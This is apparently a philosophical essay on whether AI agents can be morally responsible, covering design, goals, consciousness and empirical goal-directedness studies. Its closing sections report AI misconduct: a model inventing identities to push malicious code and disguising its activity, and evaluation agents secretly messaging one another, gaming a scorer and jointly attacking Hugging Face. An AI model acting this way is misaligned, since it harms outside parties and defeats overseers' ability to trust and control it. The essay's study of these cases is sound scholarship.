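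An AI agent is more like Ernie than like Plum in the first case, since its developer shapes it in advance and may not intervene when it acts. But the developer knows far less than Diana did and almost certainly never thought about the clinic's refrigerator. I doubt that the developer's ignorance affects the agent's own responsibility.

If Diana had combined the atoms at random and happened to produce the same egg, Ernie would have had the same character and reasons. Her foresight makes her more responsible for the result without reducing his control.

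If these arguments show that the AI agent is not responsible, they also show that the clerk is not responsible in a deterministic world. Anyone who wants to excuse only the AI agent needs a reason to think that being designed undermines responsibility more than being determined does.

### Design, goals and tools

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that designing a machine subjects it to what the philosopher Robert Kane calls *covert nonconstraining control*. A manipulator controls people in this way by giving them the beliefs and desires that will lead them to do what he wants. They do as they please, without noticing that someone else has arranged what pleases them. Courtenage argues that designers must likewise build in a goal and ways of evaluating options, because otherwise they couldn't be sure that the machine would serve their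 purpose. He concludes that the machine is always excused from moral responsibility.

He doesn't think limited options alone excuse anyone. If a schemer will let you do only things that harm your neighbour, and you cheerfully steal the neighbour's identity, you may still be to blame. But you have an excuse if the schemer has made you unable even to conceive of leaving your neighbour alone.

Courtenage thinks randomness doesn't make a machine responsible either. A person who rolls a die to decide what to do has chosen to rely on it, but a machine's use of random numbers is another part of its design. Companies also have designers, but he thinks they can be responsible because manipulation excuses an agent only when it is total, and a company's human members bring in a will that its charter didn't create.

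That last condition is a problem for his argument. A language model learns much about what matters from the writing of millions of people, most of whom had no plans for it. Its developer selects the texts and rewards some outputs over others, but this strong influence isn't obviously total. Courtenage allows that a sufficiently general or "weak" design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible, and compares this with the influence of teachers, which we don't normally treat as an excuse. He doesn't say how general or weak the design must be.

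In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa accepts that AI systems have a minimal kind of agency and can set their own sub-goals, but she argues that their higher goals come from the people who design and approve them. An animal's goals, such as survival, come from its biology, and human adults can act on goals of their own. In the clinic, switching off the refrigerator was the AI agent's sub-goal, while lowering the bill was the clinic's goal. Popa concludes that people remain responsible.

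Her account works well for the typed request but less well for a policy that learned to lower the meter reading and keeps lowering it after the meter breaks. Nobody wanted the policy to do this. Popa would call it a failure to serve the human goal, and the designers should fix it, but human goals don't explain what the policy is pursuing. The origin of a goal also doesn't always settle whose it is. A nurse may have gone into nursing because her mother wanted her to, but have since made the work entirely her own.

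In *Tools are for the worker*, the theologian Andrew Davison (2024) revives the scholastic idea of an instrument. He treats machine learning as an *instrumental cause*, which by definition acts only because an agent moves it. In *AI meets theology*, an interview from Christ Church, Oxford, he says of instruments that "they don't act; we act with them". He adds that Aquinas gave instruments real credit for what they produce. It is truer to say that the sculptor carved the statue, but in a sense the chisel produced it too.

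The comparison to an instrument fits much software very well, and it explains why people can do things with a tool that they couldn't do without it. The clinic's AI agent strains the comparison because it was asked only for a lower bill and picked out the refrigerator itself as a way to get one. A chisel doesn't select its marble, and Aquinas's arrow doesn't choose its target. But selecting a means on someone's behalf isn't the same as having an end of one's own, so Davison can still say that the agent is an instrument, though an unusually versatile one.

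Aquinas didn't think that being moved by something else rules out owning one's ends, since he believed that God moves human wills too. Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, likewise doesn't think that an end set by a constructor prevents an AI from having virtue, as long as "virtue" means only a stable disposition to perform well. He doubts that AI could have the fuller human virtues, but for other reasons, such as its lack of emotions.

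### Creatures with a maker

People didn't choose their first ends either. They evolved to feel hunger and to like company, and their parents instilled many of their other ends in early childhood. If people were responsible only for pursuing ends they had created themselves, nobody would be responsible for anything. List makes a similar point about the law. A judge asks whether the defendant could choose and control his actions, but doesn't require him to have controlled everything that formed his character.

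Developers have purposes and evolution does not, but that difference doesn't show that a designed system can't own its ends. Parents have purposes for their children too, sometimes very definite ones, and the children still answer for themselves once they grow up. A better distinction is between influences that work through a person's judgment, such as arguing with the clerk, and those that bypass it, such as hypnosis.

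An influence can bypass a capacity for judgment only if that capacity already exists. Training by rewards doesn't offer a model reasons, but it differs from hypnosis because a model at the start of training, like a baby, has no such capacity to bypass. If an AI agent ever came to assess its own ends, a developer who then altered them by adjusting its parameters would be doing something much closer to hypnotising the clerk.

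The philosopher David Danks and the computer scientist Mike Kirby describe an older version of the problem in National Catholic Reporter's *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*. Medieval theologians asked how people could be responsible if God had made them and knew what they would do. Many answered by assigning different parts of a decision to the intellect and the will. On a rainy day, the intellect determines that you should take an umbrella, and the will picks the red one or the blue one. The will is responsible for less when the intellect determines more of the decision.

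Danks and Kirby apply this to a self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian on its way to pick up a passenger. The developers supply the taxi's "intellect", meaning its methods of learning and responding. If the developers specified exactly how it should behave at crossings, they are responsible. If the taxi came to a crossing with unusual markings, or had learned something the developers hadn't intended, its own "will" selected the action, and the taxi is responsible. Danks and Kirby don't fully agree on what should follow from that.

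The parallel is useful because it lets a maker share responsibility with what it makes. But the taxi's "will" is only what its developers left unspecified, which doesn't give it the power to choose. A dog's trainer also leaves much of the dog's behavior unspecified. Danks and Kirby say that most philosophers require a moral agent to be able to shape its own values, and that such taxis almost certainly can't. Aquinas would have required more of a will than the ability to pick an umbrella, since the will he described can refuse an end.

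### Revising an inherited end

If what matters is what an agent can do with its ends, the clerk's advantage over the AI agent may be that she can give up one of hers. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) argues that an AI system would need a similar ability to have its own ethics and not just its engineers'. It would have to work out moral principles for itself, intend to follow them, and revise them when it found them inconsistent. Lu excludes adjustments that a system makes because of external rewards. A military drone that learns in simulation to avoid hitting medics because doing so scores more points hasn't reconsidered any of its ends.

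Lu compares this with two game-playing programs. Deep Blue won at chess through massive calculation and rules that people had supplied. AlphaGo and its successors found new strategies in Go, in some cases by playing against themselves, and professional players began to study those strategies. Lu thinks that it became natural to credit AlphaGo with insight of its own, and that an AI system might similarly earn credit for its own morality. The comparison supports a weaker claim, because AlphaGo changed how people thought about winning at Go but did not evaluate whether winning, the goal its makers had set, was worthwhile.

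Courtenage doubts that any machine could do better, because a machine that rewrites its own design must judge the changes by standards that came from that design. If it revises those standards, it must use others from the same source, and so on. This is also true of people. When the clerk decides that saving money matters less than she thought, she relies on her concern for the patients, which she may have learned from her parents. She might later question that concern in light of something else. She never judges her ends independently of everything she has inherited, and she doesn't need to, as long as she can question each end in light of others.

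To revise an inherited end, an agent needs at least one other end to judge it by, as the clerk who can refuse a saving does. That judgment must also change what the agent does, and the change must last. Suppose the AI agent reads the inventory, writes that no saving could justify the loss of the vaccines, and leaves the refrigerator on. If it gets the same request next week and has no trace of that conclusion, it has set the end aside once but hasn't revised it. A record of the conclusion might be enough if the agent acted on it because it still understood the reason for it, and not just because the record was there.

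Sekatskaya adds that the change must come from within and fit the agent's *personality frame*, meaning its stable preferences, reasoning capacities and higher-order goals. This rules out changes imposed by a programmer. But the requirement seems too conservative, since some of the changes people most admire go against a person's original character. A man who grew up in a violent gang and gives up violence may have to change his higher-order goals as well. Perhaps it is enough that he can explain the change by something he already cared about, such as a child he doesn't want to frighten.

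Developers have a reason to be wary of building machines that can refuse a goal. As Courtenage says, people make machines to be sure of reaching certain goals, and a machine that can refuse makes them less sure. The clinic takes the same risk with its staff. A clerk who can refuse to save money at the patients' expense can also refuse for a bad reason, and the manager would then ask her to explain herself.

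## Must a responsible agent be conscious?

The clerk can explain why she pulled the plug, change course when her reason turns out to be a bad one, and give up an aim she inherited. We can imagine a machine that does all of this just as well but isn't conscious. Some philosophers think it couldn't be to blame for anything, because only a conscious being can be morally responsible.

They mean *phenomenal consciousness*, or subjective experience. A being has this if there is something it is like to be that being, such as how it feels to burn a hand on a stove. *Sentience* usually has a narrower meaning, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. *Access consciousness* requires only that a system can use a piece of information in its memory and reasoning, whether or not having the information feels like anything.

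This dispute is separate from the one about ends. The clinic's dog is almost certainly conscious, and it was pursuing a goal, yet hardly anyone blames it for the spoiled vaccines. So consciousness and goal pursuit together are not enough for responsibility. But consciousness could still be necessary, along with the clerk's other abilities.

| | Conscious | Not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues ends but can't answer for what it does | The dog | The thermostat |
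| Can answer for what it does | The clerk | Disputed |

There are arguments from punishment, guilt and moral understanding that a responsible agent must be conscious. Someone could accept any one of them and reject the others, though they are easy to confuse.

### Punishing something that feels nothing

Philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* starts from two capacities that most accounts of moral agency require: choosing one's acts freely and knowing right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong includes having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Himma thinks every item on this list presupposes consciousness, though the list doesn't mention it. One of his reasons is that it is rational to praise or punish only beings that can experience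 states such as pride and shame.

Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, finds a similar argument in Robert Sparrow's work on autonomous weapons. It runs roughly like this:

1. An agent is morally responsible only if others could, in principle, appropriately punish it, if only by blaming it.
2. Nobody can punish a being that can't suffer.
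3. A being without consciousness can't suffer.
4. So a being without consciousness isn't morally responsible.

One could deny the second step, since a fine is a punishment even for someone who doesn't mind paying it. But a fine takes away something that most people value, and an unconscious machine probably doesn't value anything. The philosopher Carissa Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would be only for show, because losing freedom is a punishment only for a being that values freedom.

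The first step is more doubtful. Bernáth can allow for blaming the dead, since somebody could have punished them while they were alive. But it is also possible to deserve blame when blaming would achieve nothing. Suppose the clerk takes a drug that removes all feeling of shame for a month, and she pulls the plug in the second week. A reprimand won't hurt her, but she still seems to be to blame. (This doesn't settle the matter, because she could have felt shame without the drug, and the machine never could.)

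The Spanish-language magazine article *¿Pueden ser responsables las máquinas?* (Letras Libres, 2023) raises a further difficulty, which is that people sometimes punish animals without thinking them morally responsible. If punishing a machine would be a farce, the machine must differ from an animal in some other way. The obvious difference is that punishment can hurt a dog, but this suggests only that punishment requires the ability to suffer. Whether blame requires it too depends on whether blaming is a way of punishing. Bernáth thinks blame is either a mild punishment or an attitude that goes with a readiness to punish. Angela Smith thinks blame involves a demand for justification, so she could reply that the machine need only be able to meet that demand.

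### Guilt and remorse

Bernáth has a better argument for the importance of feeling. Suppose you blame someone, and she replies that you have good reason to be angry, that she should have acted differently, and that she will do better in future, but that she feels nothing. Bernáth thinks you would be baffled, and would wonder whether there had been any point in blaming her rather than just telling her what she had done wrong. If she had done something evil, you would still be angry and would want her to feel worse. He concludes that the aim of blame is to evoke painful emotions such as guilt and shame, and that anyone who denies this needs a strong argument.

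If the clerk feels guilty about the vaccines, she normally recognises that she wronged the patients, wants to make up for it, is less likely to do it again, and feels bad. A machine without consciousness could conceivably do all of this except feel bad, so the argument depends on whether feeling bad matters in its own right.

People who think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer will say that a responsible agent must be conscious. Others may care only that the clerk admits what she did and replaces the vaccines. But a patient could fairly complain that an admission isn't worth much from someone who feels no guilt. Perhaps a being incapable of guilt couldn't be *accountable* in the full sense that interested Strawson, although others could still ask it to justify itself.

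Psychopaths are the closest real-world test case. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, notes that they have normal intelligence, and some have a high IQ, but they show no genuine guilt or remorse. They can report what other people consider wrong without having moral convictions themselves. She agrees with Neil Levy that they are not full moral agents. Because psychopaths can feel pain, she claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, not that it is sufficient. She suggests that moral emotions, which depend on sentience, may also be necessary.

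Psychopaths may instead understand morality perfectly well but not care about it, in which case they are moral agents who act badly. Or they may fail to be moral agents because they are poor at governing themselves in general, rather than because they lack guilt. When several defects occur together, it is hard to tell which one removes responsibility. Psychopaths are also conscious, so they are better evidence about whether responsibility requires guilt than about whether it requires consciousness.

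### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a *zombie* is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz asks whether a zombie could be a moral agent. A *moral zombie* would give to charity and betray its friends as people do, but it would feel no joy at saving a life and no guilt at taking one. She thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some of their work, such as selecting job candidates.

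Her main argument concerns understanding, so it would apply even if nobody ever punished anyone:

1. To understand what it means to hurt someone, an agent must know from experience what pain is like.
2. An agent that feels nothing has no such experience, and nothing matters to it.
3. An agent to which nothing matters can't act for moral reasons.
4. An agent that can't act for moral reasons isn't morally responsible.

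Suppose a moral zombie is standing on a woman's foot. She asks it to move because it is hurting her, and it moves. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to the reason she gave, because it has never felt pain. Likewise, if a robot offers to carry somebody's heavy shopping, the person's sore arms only trigger an instruction and don't give the robot a reason to help. The robot's values, if we call them that, would be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

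She thinks a moral agent needs at least some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, though it needn't have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. Bernáth similarly argues that an unconscious care robot could follow all the rules of good care without understanding why the rules are good. He adds that people revise the morality they grew up with in light of what they have felt. If he is right, consciousness may also help an agent revise its ends.

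Véliz has other reasons for denying that algorithms are moral agents that are less closely connected with sentience. For example, she says that you can't persuade an algorithm, only program it. This is less obvious than it was when she wrote in 2021, because an AI agent can now read a typed objection and change its plan. But even if she is right, being unable to respond to reasons would be enough to keep a system from being responsible, whatever it felt.

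She also worries that treating algorithms as moral agents would let the people behind them escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful about calling algorithms moral agents, but it doesn't show that they couldn't be. If two clerks pull the plug together, neither is less to blame because the other took part, so blaming an algorithm needn't excuse the people behind it.

### Semler's robot

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025), the philosopher Jen Semler asks whether a being that is never conscious of anything could be a moral agent. This is a different question from whether people must be conscious of their reasons on each occasion. She imagines philosophers helping engineers to build a robot that is a moral agent. The engineers can give it any sophisticated ability except consciousness. Semler identifies four capacities that moral agency requires and argues that the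 robot could have them all, though she accepts that it would need access consciousness.

Her first capacity is *action*. On the standard theory, acting intentionally requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this doesn't feel like anything to her. Desires are harder, since wanting something often does have a feeling to it. But Thea may want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling anything in particular. Many philosophers define a desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action. Some instead define it by the pleasure of getting or expecting what one wants. Semler objects that if satisfying a desire *causes* the pleasure, the pleasure can't be the desire itself.

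The robot would also need *moral concepts*, such as promise, pain and wrongness. A person can have the concept of sandpaper without ever having touched any, but someone who has never felt pain seems to be missing the main thing about it. Semler replies that we also have a third-person concept of pain, which we use to think about other people's pain. A robot with only this concept could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. She thinks this would be enough for the robot to know its obligations.

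Raffaele Rodogno argued that nobody can fully grasp wrongness without moral emotions. He compared someone who lacks them to a blind woman whose device tells her the frequency of the light from everything she touches. He thought she could draw many correct conclusions about colours but couldn't grasp why some are calming, since this depends on how they look. Semler answers that the woman surely has *some* concept of red, and that she could learn that blue calms people and even how it does so in the brain. Semler's reply seems right, but it leaves open whether the woman's concept is good enough for every purpose, such as decorating a hospital.

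The third capacity is *responsiveness to moral reasons*, which Semler divides into several abilities. Suppose Aleks can get home faster by a route on which he would injure a bystander. To respond to moral reasons, he must notice the injury as morally relevant, count it as a reason against the route, and be able to change his plans because of it. A person can have one of these abilities and lack another. Someone who is bad at reading faces may know that pain is a reason to stop but fail to notice that anyone is in pain. But people can learn of pain by being told about it, and can weigh it without feeling anything themselves.

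Véliz objects that a moral agent must *feel* the pull of a reason. Semler grants that feelings usually guide people, and that someone without them might be slow to notice when someone needs help. But people also reason their way to decisions that go against their strongest feelings, and fear or self-interest often misleads them, so the way human beings normally respond to reasons needn't be the only way.

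Semler's last capacity is *moral understanding*, which means knowing why an act is right or wrong. Someone who looked everything up in a moral rulebook might always do the right thing without understanding why it was right. Semler borrows a list of the abilities that understanding adds from the philosopher Alison Hills, including following another person's explanation, giving one in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. A robot that understood why it is wrong to let the vaccines spoil should see without help that it is also wrong to let a visitor's insulin spoil. None of these abilities seems to require feeling.

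This is the weakest step in Semler's argument. She points out that someone who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters that another person is one, and that people see why hurting an octopus is wrong without knowing what it is like to be an octopus. But the people in her examples are all conscious, and they may be extending what they know from their own experience, which the robot couldn't do. Semler admits this, and also that her claim is partly speculative because no known being has moral understanding without consciousness.

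She replies that her opponents must explain how a little experience of pain could help anyone understand so much else, since stubbing a toe doesn't teach anyone what it is to be a refugee. The challenge is fair, but one possible answer is that a person who has stubbed a toe has learned firsthand that something can be *bad for* the one it happens to, even if they may need to be told many other things about refugees. The robot would have to take even this on trust, and it might learn to use the word "bad" perfectly without knowing why people care whether something is bad.

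Semler can't see why a zombie's lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible if it harms someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. Véliz thinks the idea of such an agent is incoherent. The example seems convincing only to those who already agree with Semler that understanding doesn't require feeling, so it is unlikely to settle whether a responsible agent must be conscious.

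Véliz and Semler also disagree about motivation. Véliz follows David Hume in thinking that beliefs never move anyone to act morally without feelings. Semler answers that the robot could desire other people's welfare and act on this desire without feeling it. She adds that most philosophers reject the view that people act only for their own pleasure, and that Kantians think morality shouldn't depend on feelings. Her answer depends on her account of desire. If nothing can matter to a being that doesn't feel, a state that merely steers the robot toward helping people may not be a desire.

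Semler says her conclusion can be taken to mean either that the robot would be a moral agent or that anyone who denies this must now say exactly what it lacks. She makes a good case for the second claim.

### The Extension Argument

There is an older route to the same conclusion, which Bernáth calls the *Extension Argument* because it extends responsibility from people to machines. He finds all of it in the work of Daniel Dennett and the legal theorist Jaap Hage, and parts of it in Sullins and others. It has four premises:

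1. There is no deep difference between highly developed unconscious machines and adult humans that matters for moral responsibility.
2. If there is no such difference, we should decide whether to hold either of them responsible by looking at the results of doing so.
3. It could turn out that holding the machines responsible would have good results overall.
4. If holding a certain kind of being responsible has good results overall, then beings of that kind are responsible.

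So unconscious machines might be responsible. Hage supports the first premise by arguing that conscious experience has no effect on the physical world. On his view, a state of the clerk's brain moved her hand, and her experience of deciding played no part. If experience has no effect on what people do, a machine's lack of it can hardly matter to whether the machine is responsible.

Bernáth objects that the argument is inconsistent about moral convictions. It uses science to reject the common conviction that consciousness matters for responsibility, then relies on other, more controversial moral convictions for its second and fourth premises. If such convictions are unreliable, those premises have no support. A defender could answer that moral convictions are generally reliable and that science has refuted only this one, but this would require very strong scientific evidence, and Bernáth doesn't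 think the evidence is that strong. Some philosophers still defend the view that experience affects what people do, and brain experiments haven't ruled out that unconscious activity prepares an action without settling which action it will be.

The fourth premise also has the same problem as Schlick's theory, because being responsible for something isn't the same as being useful to blame for it.

None of this refutes Semler, because she doesn't claim that experience has no effects or that good results would make anyone responsible. Bernáth's point about the care robot is a more serious problem for her, because it challenges the claim that a being without consciousness could understand why moral rules are good.

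### Companies

People often blame companies, although hardly anyone thinks companies have conscious experiences. The philosopher Kendy Hess treats companies as nonconscious Kantian agents that can have moral obligations of their own. If she is right, a responsible agent needn't itself be conscious.

But companies have conscious members. Bernáth finds it intuitively plausible that a group can be responsible only because its members are conscious, and Semler recognises that her opponents can make this argument. One test of this idea is whether a company's decisions are ever really its own. Suppose the clinic has three directors and a rule that it will replace the refrigerator only if the old one is unreliable *and* the clinic can afford a new one.

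| | Is it unreliable? | Can we afford a new one? | Should we replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two reasons and then applies its rule, the clinic will replace the refrigerator, even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases like this to argue that a group's judgments can differ from those of its members. So the clinic's decision isn't just the sum of the directors' decisions, and the directors' consciousness doesn't make the clinic conscious.

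Still, everyone who voted knows what it is like to be ill. If the board's rule led to something monstrous, a director might be horrified and call another meeting to reconsider it. Companies are therefore good evidence that a responsible agent needn't be conscious *as a whole*, but they give little reason to think that an agent with no conscious parts could be responsible.

A purer test would be a company that replaced its directors one by one with software until no humans were left. Someone who thinks the company would stop being responsible when the last director left should be able to say what she contributed. Her departure might well make a difference if she understood what the decisions meant for patients and could act on that understanding. It is much less clear why her departure would matter if she only signed whatever the software produced.

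### Unfit for some decisions

Even if a nonconscious machine could be a moral agent, it might not be the right one to make every moral decision. *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (Semler, 2025) argues against a view Semler calls *Indifference*, which holds that there is never a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a nonconscious one to make a moral decision. The view has some appeal. If two doctors are equally good at medicine and moral reasoning, it seems not to matter which of them decides, and preferring a human to an equally good machine may look like prejudice in favour of one's own species.

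Semler argues that some decisions call for more than moral agency. Her objection rests on two differences between people and nonconscious agents, not on people making better decisions. Others can wrong a person but, she assumes, not a nonconscious agent. People also feel emotions, while a nonconscious agent would have at most something that works like emotion. She thinks these differences matter when a decision involves a relationship or certain forms of responsibility.

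Suppose a clinic has one dose of a vaccine left and two patients who need it. A machine might weigh their claims as fairly as anyone could, but the patient who goes without may reasonably want the decision to be made by someone who could have been in her position and who will be troubled by having turned her away. She would have no such reason to care who chose the clinic's electricity supplier, even though that choice can raise moral questions too.

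If Semler is right, people who want to keep machines from making certain decisions need to explain what consciousness would contribute to those decisions, but they don't need to prove that machines can't be moral agents. She makes this point about robot judges in her earlier article. If a robot could be a moral agent and still be the wrong one to pass sentence, it isn't enough to object that it lacks moral agency.

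### The Catholic position

In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that gives a detailed argument that AI systems are not responsible agents. According to Filipović's commentary, also titled *Antiqua et nova*, the note's argument is that human beings are spiritual and cognitive but also have bodies and live in relationships, which lets them, and only them, understand and reflect on reality as a whole. This ability makes them free, and their freedom makes them moral actors. Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas* adds that the note ties intelligence in the fullest sense to conscience, responsibility and the soul.

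Pope Leo XIV addressed the subject in his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which has more authority in the Church than the note. Paragraph 99 connects AI's lack of responsibility with its lack of experience, a body and a conscience.

Much of this argument is philosophical, in that one can accept or reject it without any view about God. The claims about experience and the body are close to those of Véliz, who suspects that feeling may depend on having a body like ours, with a heart that beats faster when we are excited. The claim that only human beings can understand reality as a whole is philosophical too, and Filipović criticises part of the contrast it draws between people and machines. He points out that people always use technologies and other tools to approach the truth, so human understanding isn't as separate from machines as the note implies.

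Conscience belongs to both philosophy and theology. An atheist can accept conscience as the ability to judge one's own acts, which resembles Aquinas's power to judge one's own judgments. The idea is theological if conscience means hearing a law that God has written in the human heart. The soul is theological insofar as the Church teaches that God creates each one directly, although Aquinas also argued on philosophical grounds that the intellect isn't material.

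Conscience has to explain more of an agent's responsibility than experience or a body does. The dog has experiences, a living body and close relationships with the clinic's staff, and Catholics don't hold it responsible either. If the Church's tradition is right about the angels, a responsible agent doesn't always need a body. Aquinas thought that angels have no bodies and that some of them sinned.

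## Which of these conditions do current AI systems meet?

A responsible agent needs abilities that researchers can test for, whether or not it also needs a body or a conscience. The clerk pursues an end, knows how her means lead to it, can give up that end for a reason, can say why she acted, and can tell a moral reason from an irrelevant detail. Researchers have recently looked for something like each of these abilities in AI systems. Their tests don't measure experience, so they don't help settle the dispute about consciousness. The tests also cover very different systems, from small models that anyone can download to unreleased ones inside OpenAI, so a result for one may not hold for another.

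### Pursuing a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), was an early attempt to measure goals in AI systems. It builds on Dennett's intentional stance. You pick a quantity that the system might be trying to maximise, called its *utility*, and work out how well that guess predicts the system's behaviour while assuming as little else about it as possible. The better the prediction, the more goal-directed the system is toward that utility. A fridge thermostat should score well, because assuming that it wants the cabinet at 5 degrees predicts when the compressor will start much better than chance does.

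Every system would score well if the utility could be defined in any way. For example, a program that sends random commands perfectly maximises the utility "send exactly those commands". MacDermott and colleagues therefore allow the utility to depend only on chosen variables, such as the temperature of the cabinet, that exclude the system's own actions.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that many earlier measures confuse having a goal with being good at reaching it. A clerk who can't add up and a clerk who can't be bothered may save the clinic equally little. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities toward a given goal, and they measure it like this:

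goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Researchers tested eight language models in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement was slightly off. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model's accuracy when it is asked only to measure would let it build towers averaging 17 centimetres, but its actual towers average 16.2. It has gained 1.2 of the possible 2 centimetres over random choice, so its score is 0.6.

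Most of the models scored below the maximum of 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall a little short on tasks that required gathering information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse.

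Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to finish quickly, and this background goal could compete with careful measuring. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a lack of effort, nor does it show that a system has no goal. A thermostat would presumably score close to 1 because it always makes full use of its one ability, so a high score doesn't show that a system is sophisticated.

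The tests date from March and April 2025, and some more recent agents have worked on a task for days. Such agents are almost certainly goal-directed by the definition that covers the thermostat and the dog. It is harder to find out what happens inside them as they pursue a goal.

### Representing the end and the means

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. The model had to reach a goal square in a maze, shown as a grid of text, one step at a time. It took more wrong steps in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. But rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on how a particular maze was oriented.

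They then put a locked door across the route and a key elsewhere in the maze. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time, which looks like knowing how a means relates to an end. But when they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were toward the key. In another maze, with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, it took the key 67 per cent of the time.

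Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This is a little like how food attracts Aquinas's dog, since the model went for the key whether or not it led anywhere. But people who know what keys are for might also grab the key if they have played a lot of video games.

To see whether anything inside the model worked as a map, the researchers trained a small separate network, called a *probe*, to predict what was in each square from the model's internal numbers. The probe was right for about 70 per cent of the squares. It tended to blur the positions of the agent and the goal, but even in the largest mazes its best guesses of those positions were off by less than two steps on average. The researchers used another probe to test for plans. It could often predict the model's next move, and it got all of the next five moves right about 7 per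 cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing.

The recovered maps also helped explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the maze that the probe recovered. The model may have been pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map, much as a clerk who unplugs the wrong appliance because she misread a label is still trying to save money.

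A probe can read a map in the model even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether it does, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal numbers with those it produced for a maze with the goal or the agent in a different place. This had no effect when they did it in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had found the map. The model's moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain other points in the text. They therefore leave open whether the map causes the moves.

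*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* likewise proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish mechanisms that store a goal from those that only appear to. A traditional chess engine is an easier case than a language model because programmers wrote the part that looks ahead from each move to its consequences, so researchers don't have to search for it with a probe.

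Even if a map clearly caused the moves, that would show only that the model represents where its goal is and how to get there. It wouldn't show that the model treats the goal as one of several it could pursue. A maze contains nothing else to pursue, except perhaps a key.

More capable models pursue goals by means that nobody suggested. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by the British government's AI Security Institute. The model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, invented several identities, and tried to persuade one of them to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie calls this anecdotal evidence of *instrumental goals*, meaning goals that nobody programmed but that help a system reach its existing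 goal. This is only one incident, but the steps fit together much too well for a system that was just reacting to its immediate situation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An agent that is good at finding means may still be unable to give up its end when there is a good reason to. Something close to a test of this happened by accident in July 2026. OpenAI was running an evaluation in which agents had to break into pieces of software, and each had to bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened. (METR evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation.)

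Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained a flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. Mainly to learn how the scorer worked, about 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

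The agents' written reasoning is unusually good evidence of what they were after. For Aquinas, someone who knows an end as an end grasps the thing she seeks, sees it as something to seek, and understands how the means relate to it. The evidence is strongest for the third. The agents set traps that would send back information about the scorer, divided up the work, and changed tactics when one approach was blocked. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating told others to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs they were supposed to break into. When they found none, it seems to have abandoned the attack, though METR notes that it may have run out of budget.

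It is also fairly clear that the agents with impossible tasks sought a passing score, while OpenAI wanted to know whether they could exploit particular flaws in software. These agents resemble the trained policy that keeps lowering the reading on a faulty meter, though it was meant to lower the bill.

It is much less clear whether the agents understood the score as something to seek. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the rest, which looks like giving up one goal for another. But the agents that recruited them often picked ones with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose.

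They were much less willing to give up the attack. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already using the message board quickly joined in. METR says they realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent refused, after reasoning that the others' actions were malicious.

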